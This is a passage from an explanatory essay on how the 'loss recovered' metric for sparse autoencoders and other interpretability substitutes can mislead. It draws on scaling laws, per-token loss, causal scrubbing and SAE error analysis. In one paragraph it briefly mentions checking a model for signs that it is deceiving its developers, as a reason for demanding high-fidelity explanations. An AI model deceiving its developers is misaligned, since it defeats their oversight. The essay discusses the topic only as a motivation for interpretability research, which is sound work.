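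The paper also defines the compute equivalent differently, as the share of the model's own training compute that had been used when its loss was equal to L_sub. This tends to give a higher percentage than a comparison with the best model for each budget, because a partly trained model is too large for the amount of text it has seen and is worse than a smaller model trained with the same compute. By the Chinchilla constants, a loss that the best model reaches with 10% of the compute would appear about 13% of the way through the original run. The difference can be larger in practice, because developers usually shrink the training updates towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss late in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that comparisons with other methods are difficult because so few papers report the metric.

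### From loss to task accuracy

A model trained with a tenth of the compute does not have a tenth of the abilities. To judge how much capability is missing at a given excess loss, we also need to know how performance on tasks changes with loss.

On some tasks, capability changes suddenly as loss falls. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and tested them at many points during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On several benchmarks, including one of school mathematics problems and one of multiple-choice exam questions, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then improved. In the invented example, a substitute that scores 97.1% raises the loss from 2.0 nats to 2.32. If those losses were on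 the same scale as Du and colleagues', the model with the substitute would do no better than guessing on those benchmarks. The threshold depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so it does not automatically apply to another model.

Gadre and colleagues, by contrast, found in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) that the average error over a set of tasks fell smoothly as the loss fell. They used this curve to predict the average error of larger models from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. On a curve like this, an excess loss of 0.1 nats moderately reduces performance rather than suddenly eliminating a skill.

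The two findings can both be right. If separate tasks improve suddenly but at different losses, their average can still improve smoothly. An average over tasks is therefore reassuring about general performance, but it is weak evidence about whether a substitute has removed a particular ability.

Tasks with long answers can be especially sensitive to a small excess loss, because the loss is an average per token and the excess adds up over the answer. An excess of 0.13 nats per token makes a typical passage of 50 tokens about 700 times less probable. Accuracy on a mathematics problem would fall by much less, since a correct solution can take many forms and the model may make up for a poor step later. But a model has more chances to fail when it has to get a long chain of steps right than when it only has to choose the next word.

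Greenblatt and Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind gated SAEs, discussed the GPT-3.5 comparison in the comments on the dialogue. Conmy argued that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge SAEs by how well they explain specific, narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed in principle. If GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on some task, an explanation that preserves 80% of GPT-4's performance must contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks. His example was programming problems, where one can count correct solutions. But he expected preserving 80% of the accuracy to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, and he pointed out that most published results measured only the loss.

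In the dialogue, Buck Shlegeris, the other main sceptic, proposed a direct test of this. Researchers would take a task that a large model does far better than a small one, derive an explanation of how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. The explanation would pass if the small model then got 80% of the way to the large model's performance. Neel Nanda, the most optimistic participant, suggested a variant using difficult exam questions, in which researchers would look for a circuit in the large model that keeps 80% of its advantage over the small one when they ablate everything else. Greenblatt thought Shlegeris's version would be much harder than anything the field had done. Nanda expected that a large enough circuit would always reach 80%, so the open question was whether a small one could.

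Both versions use the small model's performance as the baseline. They also measure performance on the task directly, so there is no need to guess how a loss translates into accuracy.

### A damaged large model is not a small one

Compute equivalents compare a large model that has a substitute inside it with a smaller or less trained model that works normally. The two have the same average loss but may make different mistakes. The finding that models with equal loss perform about equally well comes from intact models, and it may not hold when a model's later layers receive altered activations.

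Conmy's second objection to the GPT-3.5 comparison is that the abilities that matter for safety might appear abruptly from one generation of models to the next. If so, the newer model could keep some of those abilities with a substitute in place, even after its loss had risen well above its predecessor's. Greenblatt could see the intuition but doubted that it would make much difference. Nanda found the comparison compelling but made a related argument in the dialogue. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, rather than from a small improvement everywhere. A substitute might preserve or lose exactly those correct answers.

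Nanda also suspected that some of the damage comes from the test, since the later layers may work poorly on unfamiliar inputs even if the substitute contains the necessary information. Shlegeris objected that the loss could just as well come from an explanation that is wrong in some important way. Greenblatt was open, at least in theory, to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which could let the later layers adapt.

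*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The researchers inserted an unaltered SAE into the language model and then fine-tuned the model around it, training only small matrices added to its weights. This removed 30% to 55% of the excess loss.

In the invented example, fine-tuning would raise a substitute's compute equivalent from 10% to between 18% and 32%. A good part of the apparent loss of compute may come from a mismatch between the SAE's output and the layers that take it as input. But fine-tuning can also teach the model new ways of predicting text, which may make up for information that the SAE did lose. In either case, 45% to 70% of the excess loss remained after fine-tuning.

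### Replies from researchers who use SAEs

In practice, compute equivalents are hard to obtain. Nanda, also an author of the gated SAE paper, said that a compute figure would be nice to have, but that it is a pain to get scaling laws precise enough. That precision matters. For an excess loss of 0.13 nats, the two sets of Chinchilla constants give compute equivalents that differ by a factor of two, even though both sets come from the same training runs.

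Conmy added that the calculation takes a lot of compute, because it requires information about smaller language models as well as the SAE. Gao replied that small models take little compute compared with the one under study, and that many model families already include them. This works well for a company like OpenAI, which trained a series of smaller models on the same plan as GPT-4, but it helps outside researchers less. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, inserted an SAE into Google's Gemma 2 9B and wanted to make the same comparison, but did not have the model's loss curves. It could say only that the remaining performance was probably equivalent to that of a model trained with significantly less compute, and suggested that running benchmarks with the SAE in place would be a better test.

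Conmy also worried that compute equivalents would not be comparable between sites, since replacing an attention output usually does much less damage than replacing the residual stream. Gao answered that this problem affects every measure based on reconstruction, because different parts of a model carry different amounts of important information. Conmy then withdrew the objection, noting that one could rescale compute figures for each site, as with the loss. But rescaling would again require choosing a baseline to count as 0%.

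A more basic reply is that an SAE can be useful even if inserting it makes the model perform like one trained with less than half the compute. In the dialogue, Nanda argued that interpretability doesn't have to explain everything about how a model does something, and that explaining an important part, or the gist, may be enough. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model has recognised a question as dangerous may need only one reliable feature, and the SAE's errors elsewhere may not matter. Greenblatt's demand for 99% applies mainly to more ambitious aims, such as checking a whole model for signs that it is deceiving its developers. Nanda accepted that trying to rule out deception by listing every feature would need an even higher standard, perhaps 99.9%.

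Some researchers who work with SAEs accept that the shortfall is equivalent to a large loss of compute and that this is easy to overlook, but they still expect the method to be useful. They would judge an SAE by whether it helps with practical tasks, and when they report its effect on prediction, they give the change in loss instead of the percentage recovered.

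## Which tokens make up the average?

All three losses in the formula are averages over tokens. Many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a substitute that handles those well can score highly even if it fails completely at something harder.

### Ten hard tokens in a thousand

Suppose researchers test a substitute on 1,000 tokens. It works almost perfectly on 990 of them. The other 10 require a rarer skill, such as recalling a detail from many pages earlier, and the substitute does no better than the ablated model on these. All losses in the table are in nats.

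| Tokens | Baseline loss | Original loss | Loss with substitute | Total baseline damage | Total excess loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 ordinary | 12 | 2 | 2.05 | 9,900 | 49.5 | 99.5% |
| 10 hard | 12 | 1 | 12 | 110 | 110 | 0% |
| All 1,000 | 12 | 1.99 | 2.15 | 10,010 | 159.5 | 98.4% |

The overall score is 98.4%, although the substitute recovers none of the loss on the hard tokens. On those tokens, the intact model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, while the model with the substitute gives it about 6 in a million. The hard tokens account for 69% of the excess loss but only 1.1% of the baseline damage, which the score uses as its divisor.

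The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on individual tokens:

loss recovered = Σ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = (baseᵢ − origᵢ) / Σⱼ (baseⱼ − origⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the loss recovered on token i alone, and the weight wᵢ is that token's share of the baseline damage. In the example, the ordinary tokens have a combined weight of 0.989 and the hard ones 0.011.

If the baseline loss is about the same on every token, as it is for a uniform guess, the weights depend only on how well the intact model predicts each token. With a baseline of 12 nats, a token that the intact model predicts with near certainty, such as the "ley" in a second mention of "Dursley", might have a loss of 0.01 nats. It adds almost nothing to L_orig but 11.99 nats to the baseline damage. A token the model predicts badly, with a loss of 7 nats, adds only 5 nats to the damage. Easy tokens therefore count for more in the divisor than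 difficult ones, and they are also far more numerous.

Using word frequencies as the baseline shifts these weights. A word that makes up 5% of the text has a loss of only 3 nats under that baseline, so common words count for less, and rare words that the model can predict from the context count for more.

When the weights are roughly equal, a substitute can score 98% while failing completely on one token in 50. Losing a skill that matters on one token in 1,000 lowers the score by at most about a tenth of a point, unless the substitute does worse than the baseline on those tokens. In practice the drop is usually smaller, because a substitute without the skill can often still make a rough prediction from the nearby words. If the loss on the 10 hard tokens rose to 5 nats instead of 12, the overall score would be 99.1%, even though the probability of the right token had dropped from 37% to below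 1%.

### Loss on individual tokens

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how loss is spread over real text. It recorded the loss of Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the same data, on each of about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors.

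Tokens with a loss close to zero were by far the most common, and the larger models had more of them. But these tokens contributed little to the average loss. Most of it came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 7 nats), depending on the size of the model.

The paper doesn't discuss loss recovered, but its measurements show how much different tokens contribute to the formula. If the baseline loss is 12 nats, each of the many tokens with near-zero loss adds almost 12 nats to the divisor, while a token with a loss of 5 to 10 bits adds between 5 and 8.5 nats. The tokens that the model predicts well therefore make up more than their proportional share of the divisor, even though L_orig depends mostly on the tokens it predicts badly.

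### What a few words of context can predict

Many tokens are easy to predict because the last few words nearly determine what comes next. An n-gram model makes such predictions without a neural network. It looks up the last n − 1 tokens in a large body of text and counts which tokens followed them. In *Infini-gram*, Liu and Min (2024) built such a model from 5 trillion tokens. It searches for the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in that collection, so n varies. Its top prediction was right for 47% of tokens.

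Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often counts like these give the same top guess as a transformer. He considered 378 rules for using up to seven tokens of context. A rule could keep a token, ignore it, or allow any other token in its place. For each prediction, he chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's top guess matched the transformer's on 79% of tokens in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and on 68% of tokens in Wikipedia articles. The transformers had 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

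These figures overstate how well the rules could replace a transformer, because Nguyen needed the transformer's own prediction to choose the rule. A single rule fixed in advance, which used the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer on only 57% of tokens in TinyStories and 44% in Wikipedia. Nguyen calls his rules descriptions of the predictions rather than explanations, since an explanation would require knowing beforehand which rule applies. Agreeing on the top guess is also a loose standard, because even the best-fitting rule would have to move an average of 27% of its probability to other tokens in TinyStories, and 39% in Wikipedia, to match the transformer's full set of probabilities.

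The agreement was also nearly the same for a better model. On Wikipedia, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a loss of 2.26 nats, compared with 2.63 for one with 160 million. The best-fitting rule agreed with the larger model on 65% of tokens and with the smaller one on 64%. This percentage therefore doesn't reflect the larger model's improvement, and treating it as the share of a model that n-grams explain would make the two models seem equally well explained.

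Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed a similar measure through training. They tested 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each snapshot, they used a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning was to that of the preceding words to predict the log-probability the model gave it in ordinary sentences. These three factors explained the most variance early in training, when they accounted for 86% to 98% of it, depending on the model. That share then fell, but stayed above 50% even in the largest models.

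The fit fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, which by then were beating the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Simple statistics therefore described the models most completely at a stage when the models could do little. The test sentences also favoured simple statistics. Each sentence stood alone, so no prediction required a fact from an earlier paragraph, and the words to be predicted were single tokens without capital letters, so none were names.

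Simple methods fall behind at longer contexts. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built a more powerful kind of n-gram model, which merges neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree instead of counting exact matches. On TinyStories, it came close to the lowest loss that seems possible with a given amount of context, but only up to about 8 tokens. Deep transformers did better with more context than that. When Das and colleagues generated text with their models, the output went from coherent words to coherent sentences as they extended the context from 3 tokens to 32.

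Lengthening the context lowers a model's average loss by less and less. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that uncertainty about the next token in TinyStories falls with context length as a power law with an exponent of 0.325, so each doubling of the context removes about a fifth of the loss that more context could still remove. If the same law held for much longer texts, context beyond 1,000 tokens could reduce the loss by only about a fifth as much as context beyond 8 tokens. A model needs this distant context to follow a long argument or contract, so a substitute could lose much of that ability with little effect on its score.

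### N-grams as an explanation of Llama

In *Dmitry's Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob uses n-grams to show why an explained share of the loss means little unless researchers also state how precise the explanation is. He imagines someone claiming to have interpreted an 80-billion-parameter Llama model by pointing out that n-grams, with n no higher than 3 or 4, account for almost all of its loss relative to the same kind of model with random weights. But an n-gram model can run on a personal computer without any training, and Vaintrob notes that it predicts text worse than GPT-1.

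Vaintrob gives no measurements, and "almost all" is probably too strong. A model with random weights has about the same loss as a uniform guess, which is 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If Llama's loss were 2 nats, an n-gram model would need a loss of 2.9 nats to score 90%. A guess from the previous word alone, with the loss of 5 nats assumed earlier, would score 66%. Elsewhere in the essay, Vaintrob says n-grams recover the majority of the loss. That is easier to defend and enough for his argument, because nobody would accept an n-gram model as an account of Llama.

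Vaintrob concludes that researchers can interpret a network only at some level of precision, and should say which level they mean. To set it, he suggests choosing a loss value and making degraded copies of the model with that loss, by randomly altering the weights while keeping them near the originals. Researchers could then repeat their experiment on a degraded copy to see whether the result holds. He adds that some papers have claimed excellent results while explaining less of the loss than word pairs do, though he calls this rare and doesn't name the papers.

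### A model made of many rare skills

N-grams cover the common cases. Michaud and colleagues also proposed a theory of what a model learns beyond them, called the quantization model. It assumes that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the skill ranked k is needed on a share of tokens

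p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token needs only one skill. The loss on it is a if the model has that skill and b if it does not. A model with the n most common skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)T(n), with T(n) ≈ n^−α / (αζ(α+1))

T(n) is the share of tokens that need a skill the model lacks. Because T(n) is a power of n, the average loss falls smoothly as the model learns more skills, even though it learns each one all at once. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also follows a power law in model size. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from the six smaller Pythia models, leaving out the largest because it did not fit the trend.

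These formulas can also show how a substitute would score if it kept the m most common skills and lost the others. With a baseline that has no skills at all, a and b cancel out, leaving

loss recovered = 1 − (T(m) − T(n)) / (1 − T(n))

The table applies this to two imaginary models, using the estimate of 0.083 for α. The numbers of skills are invented, since nobody knows how many a real model has.

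| Skills the substitute keeps | Score, model with a million skills | Score, model with a billion skills |
|---|---|---|
| Most common half | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Most common tenth | 90.8% | 95.7% |
| Most common hundredth | 79.8% | 90.4% |

By this calculation, a substitute could lose nine tenths of a model's skills and still score between 91% and 96%. Losing the same share of skills also lowers the score less in the model that has more of them. The rarest skills might not affect the measurement at all. The millionth skill would come up once in about 40 million tokens, so a test on 10 million tokens would probably contain no example of it.

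The calculation assumes that substitutes lose the rarest skills first. It does not show whether the missing part of the loss comes from rare skills or from noise. The evidence for the theory is also uneven. The theory works well on an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues designed to suit it. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which required determining whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned most subtasks suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

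Language models fit the theory less neatly. If predicting each token depended on one skill, losses would cluster around two values, but in the Pythia models they did not. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that predicting most tokens requires several skills. They also say that their theory's riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

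"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for the skills directly in 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. It grouped tokens together if changing the model's parameters would affect the loss on them in similar ways. Many of the 400 groups had an obvious theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, where the paper's theory predicts −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

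*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea to models that run short of new text. It assumes that a model can learn a skill only if its training data contain enough different tokens that use that skill, so the number of skills the model learns depends on both its size and the amount of distinct text.

### When gains offset losses

A substitute can also lower the loss on some tokens, and these gains offset the damage on others in the average. In the thousand-token example, suppose the substitute reduced the loss on each ordinary token by a ninth of a nat, from 2 nats to about 1.89. The total gain would be 110 nats, exactly matching the damage on the 10 hard tokens. The score would be 100% even though the skill behind those 10 tokens was completely gone.

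*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this effect cancellation. The post tests Redwood Research's method on small programs whose workings are known. In one example, the input is two bits and the right answer is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. The hypothesis, that the model uses only the second bit, is false.

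Causal scrubbing tests the hypothesis by replacing each input with a random one that has the same second bit. This makes the first bit random, so the model's answer becomes random too.

| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Error of intact model | Average error after the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
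| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The error changes on every input, but the average stays at 0.5. The post counts this as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly speaking, the score is undefined, because the random baseline also has an error of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero.

A second example in the post avoids this problem. The task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The model adds all of them correctly but then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces that number with a random choice between 1 and −1. In half the cases, the number stays the same and so does the error. In a quarter, a −1 becomes a 1 and the error grows to 4. In the remaining quarter, a 1 becomes a −1, which cancels the model's mistake and reduces the error to 0. The average error is still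 2. Random answers have an error of 6, so the score is 1 − 0/4, or 100%.

Cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because a perfect model's loss cannot fall. In another test from the post, the model added four digits without error, and the researchers tried all 24 hypotheses about the order in which it added them. The loss rose as the hypotheses got more of the order wrong. No language model can predict text perfectly. Its loss can fall very little on tokens where it is already near zero, but much further on the tokens at 5 to 10 bits that make up most of its average loss.

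Some of the gains and losses on individual tokens are due to chance. Suppose two continuations are equally likely, and the intact model gives each a probability of 50%. A substitute changes these to 60% and 40%. The loss falls by 0.18 nats when the first continuation occurs and rises by 0.22 when the second does, so on average it rises by only 0.02 nats. Here the average fairly measures the damage, and the changes on single tokens make it look about ten times as large. In the XOR example, however, the swaps help on certain inputs and harm on others every time the test is repeated, so the offsetting changes reflect a real difference in behaviour.

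### Why Redwood kept the average

Redwood preferred the average to a comparison of all outputs so that researchers would not have to explain noise. Its appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model with random weights, which does nothing interesting but still produces outputs that vary with the input. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this part of the appendix "rather controversial even among the authors".

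One commenter proposed comparing the two models' predictions directly, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the two sets are identical, so differences on some inputs cannot cancel differences on others. In the example of the two continuations, it equals the average rise of 0.02 nats and does not depend on which one occurred. Another commenter suggested averaging the size of the change in loss on each input, whether the loss rose or fell. That would also prevent cancellation, but it would give 0.2 nats in the same example.

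A defender of the average replied that researchers often want to explain one particular number, such as a model's average performance on test data, hoping to predict how the model will do elsewhere. If the model's features interfere with one another at random, an explanation can leave out the interference and still identify everything that makes the model perform well, but the KL divergence would penalize the omission.

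The main critic answered that a mechanism can have no effect on the average for one set of data and still matter on another. A rule for exceptional cases might hardly help on the test data but be crucial on new data. Leftover memorisation might be harmless at first and later ruin the model's answers. An explanation that omitted either would mislead readers about how the model would generalise, which is what the defender wanted to predict.

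The critic has the stronger case when researchers want to know how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Redwood's reason justifies using the average to test a claim about average performance, but not treating an unchanged average as evidence that the substitute behaves like the original. Xu and colleagues treat it that way when they use loss recovered to measure faithfulness. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual samples and reports that Redwood's researchers had started to do so.

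## Is the unrecovered loss made of rare skills or of noise?

A substitute can raise a model's loss by leaving out skills, by giving the later layers an input they handle badly, or by leaving out trivia that nobody wants explained. An unrecovered 2% is more worrying if it comes from missing skills than if it comes from the other two causes.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

The clearest evidence of missing features comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE.

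To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that responded most strongly to the prompt's last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether the explanation picked out the concept specifically. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would not have counted, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely would have. This search can miss features that respond more weakly or to a different token, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher than 60%.

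Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it came up. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and in all four, the larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that became active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million features were live, so a concept had an even chance of having a feature there if it came up a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

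By this rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of around a billion live features, over 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. The training text would probably have to grow in proportion, because a concept presumably has to appear some minimum number of times for an SAE to learn a feature for it. Checking such a dictionary for dead features would also take far more text, because a feature for a one-in-a-billion concept would stay inactive in 99% of 10-million-token samples and so would usually count as dead.

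A single concept that comes up once in a billion tokens has almost no effect on the score. If a substitute's loss is 5 nats higher each time the concept comes up, its average loss rises by 5 billionths of a nat per token. It would take 40 million such concepts, together coming up on 4% of all tokens, to raise the average loss by 0.2 nats. If zero ablation adds 11 nats, that is a shortfall of 1.8% in the loss recovered.

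There may well be enough rare concepts to make up a substantial shortfall, even if no single one would be noticeable. Templeton and colleagues speculate that their result is connected to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as common as the first. Under this law, the concepts ranked from 10 million to 100 million come up about as often in total as those ranked from 1 million to 10 million. If every missed mention added the same amount to the loss, each tenfold increase in the size of the dictionary would recover about as much loss as the one before.

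However, *Scaling Monosemanticity* measured coverage, not the loss that gaps in coverage cause. A concept without its own feature can still survive in the SAE's output, because several broader features can specify it together. In the paper's example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would be enough to identify New York City. A concept's frequency in the model's training text was also very similar to its frequency in the SAE's, so the researchers could not separate the two, though the model clearly did know the boroughs.

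Some researchers doubt that the missing features are parts of the model. In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a model that draws animals, whose later layers use only fifty variables, such as furriness, size and length of tail. An SAE trained on those layers might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe", although the layers use none of these concepts. Ever larger SAEs would then list ever rarer combinations in the data without getting closer to how the model works. Another commenter replied that language models are different because they handle a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time, so rarely active features are a natural way to describe them, even if they use a few general variables within each task.

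### Dark matter

In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs, the error levels off above zero however many features are added. Some of the error therefore probably does not come from missing features, which a large enough dictionary would capture. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may also contain something denser than features, such as random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error, which is the original activation minus the SAE's copy of it.

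They used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages. They tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear function, which makes each entry of the prediction a weighted sum of the activation's entries. They fitted the function on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest.

The linear function explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. It explained less of the variation in the error vector as a whole, between 15% and 72% depending on the SAE and about half overall. We would expect random errors to be less predictable than this, which suggests that the SAEs consistently fail to reproduce certain directions in the activations. Missing features would leave errors of this kind, since each feature is a direction.

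Engels and colleagues call the remaining half nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held at about the same level, larger SAEs had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. They also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller SAEs. Larger SAEs do add features for new concepts. For example, Anthropic's 4-million-feature SAE had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smaller one. But if the trend in Gemma continues, enlarging the SAE will never remove the nonlinear error.

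Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately, to see whether it contained undiscovered features. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. The researchers conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer undiscovered features. The differences support this conclusion, but they are small and come from the errors of a single SAE.

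Their last comparison measured how each part of the error affects the model's predictions. They ran Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's copy plus the linear part of the error, then with the copy plus the nonlinear part. Each part recovered a share of the excess loss roughly proportional to its size, with the linear part perhaps contributing slightly more. If the nonlinear error were noise that later layers ignore, restoring it would not have reduced the loss.

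An error vector includes anything the SAE wrongly added as well as anything it left out, so restoring it also removes the wrong additions. The nonlinear error therefore does not necessarily contain knowledge the SAE lost. The SAE's output alone could predict half of the nonlinear error, though the paper warns that this may be misleading because that error is partly calculated from the output.

The encoder may cause some of these mistakes by choosing a poor combination of features. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a slower search for a better combination. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. That part was smaller in SAEs that could use more features at once, so the limit on active features may be partly responsible. SAEs on the components just before the site predicted another 4% to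 14% of the nonlinear part. Most of it still has no clear cause.

### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors hurt a model's predictions much more than random errors of the same size. Using GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text, he replaced the residual stream at each layer with an SAE's reconstruction, and then with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. For attention outputs, the KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7 times as large.

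Gurnee tested several possible explanations for the gap. The SAEs' copies were slightly too short, but shortening the original activations by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap was still more than two to one when only a single token's activation was altered, so it did not require errors to add up across many positions. It also did not come from a few extreme cases, and its size did not correlate with how common the token was. This lack of correlation counts against the simplest version of the rare-skills account, although common tokens can appear in passages about rare concepts.

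He also suspected that his comparison might be unfair. If the activations have 1,000 dimensions but 500 of them have little effect on the model's output, about half of a random error falls in those 500, whereas an SAE's error may lie mainly in the dimensions that matter.

Later work supports this suspicion. Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in two follow-up studies that compared SAE errors with shifts from one real activation toward another. In one of these studies, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) scaled the errors up and down and measured how the model's predictions changed. Small errors changed the predictions little, and beyond a certain length the KL divergence rose more or less steadily. For ordinary SAEs, the curves were close to those for random errors that varied in the same directions as real activations.

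End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, produced quite different curves. Their errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, but beyond that the effect rose sharply. Training on predictions seems to steer the errors into directions that have little effect on the model's predictions, at least until the errors become large.

Ordinary SAE errors are therefore not especially strange, and Gurnee's random errors were unusually mild. The choice of comparison doesn't change the excess loss, but it does help test whether that loss is a side effect of giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. Random errors also produce unfamiliar inputs, yet they do less harm than SAE errors of the same size, so unfamiliarity alone explains the damage poorly. The direction of the error also matters, and errors do more harm along directions in which real activations vary.

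A commenter on Gurnee's result offered a fairly reassuring explanation for this, but was not confident in it. If an SAE has found the right features but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors will lie in exactly the directions the model uses. If this explanation is right, an SAE could identify a model's features well and still produce a noticeable excess loss.

Other evidence suggests that an SAE's features are not enough to describe an activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding SAE features together, copying some of the statistics of real ones. Small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's output, but small changes to the artificial activations did affect it. They conclude that real activations are more than "bags of SAE latents", or unstructured collections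 of features. The model may depend on relationships between features that an SAE's dictionary does not describe. If a substitute activation gets those relationships wrong, the damage would look like a side effect of the substitution, but it would also reflect a gap in the explanation.

### Unfamiliar inputs or a wrong explanation?

This ambiguity underlies the disagreement between Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* over whether the unrecovered loss reflects a flaw in the test or in the explanation. Nanda described how an ablation can itself disrupt a model. Replacing an output with its average changes the overall scale of the activations, which the model's normalisation steps depend on. And if one attention head normally cancels part of another's output, replacing either head disrupts that cancellation.

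Nanda's example of the two heads shows why it is hard to separate the two causes. If one head partly cancels another's output, a description of it that leaves out the cancelling is incomplete, and part of the resulting damage correctly counts against that description. Nanda accepted that it would be very bad if the unexplained half of a component's effect came from a different algorithm.

Ryan Greenblatt gave a reason to expect useful information in what an explanation leaves out. Researchers have found neurons that respond to French text, and a model may have many of them. They can't all be doing the same thing, so each probably has a more specific function. Greenblatt expected that subtracting the activity predicted by the description "responds to French" from such a neuron's real activity would leave a lot of signal. Nanda agreed that there are several French neurons, that some matter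 far more than others, and that they probably do something more nuanced than detect French.

Nanda's best example of a well-explained component is an attention head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's probability. Researchers restricted the head to roughly this behaviour and recovered 77% of the loss. A more specific account of how the head works recovered 30% to 40%.

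The researchers then looked at cases outside their definition of copy suppression where the head helped most. As Nanda remembered it, nearly all of them were variants of the same behaviour. In some, the tokenizer had split a word differently because there was no space before it. Much of this head's missing 23% may therefore come from a definition that was slightly too narrow. But the researchers sampled only from the top 5% of cases, so they had little evidence about the many places where the head has a small effect. Shlegeris did not consider 30% to 40% a complete explanation, and thought the standard might need to be "many nines of reliability".

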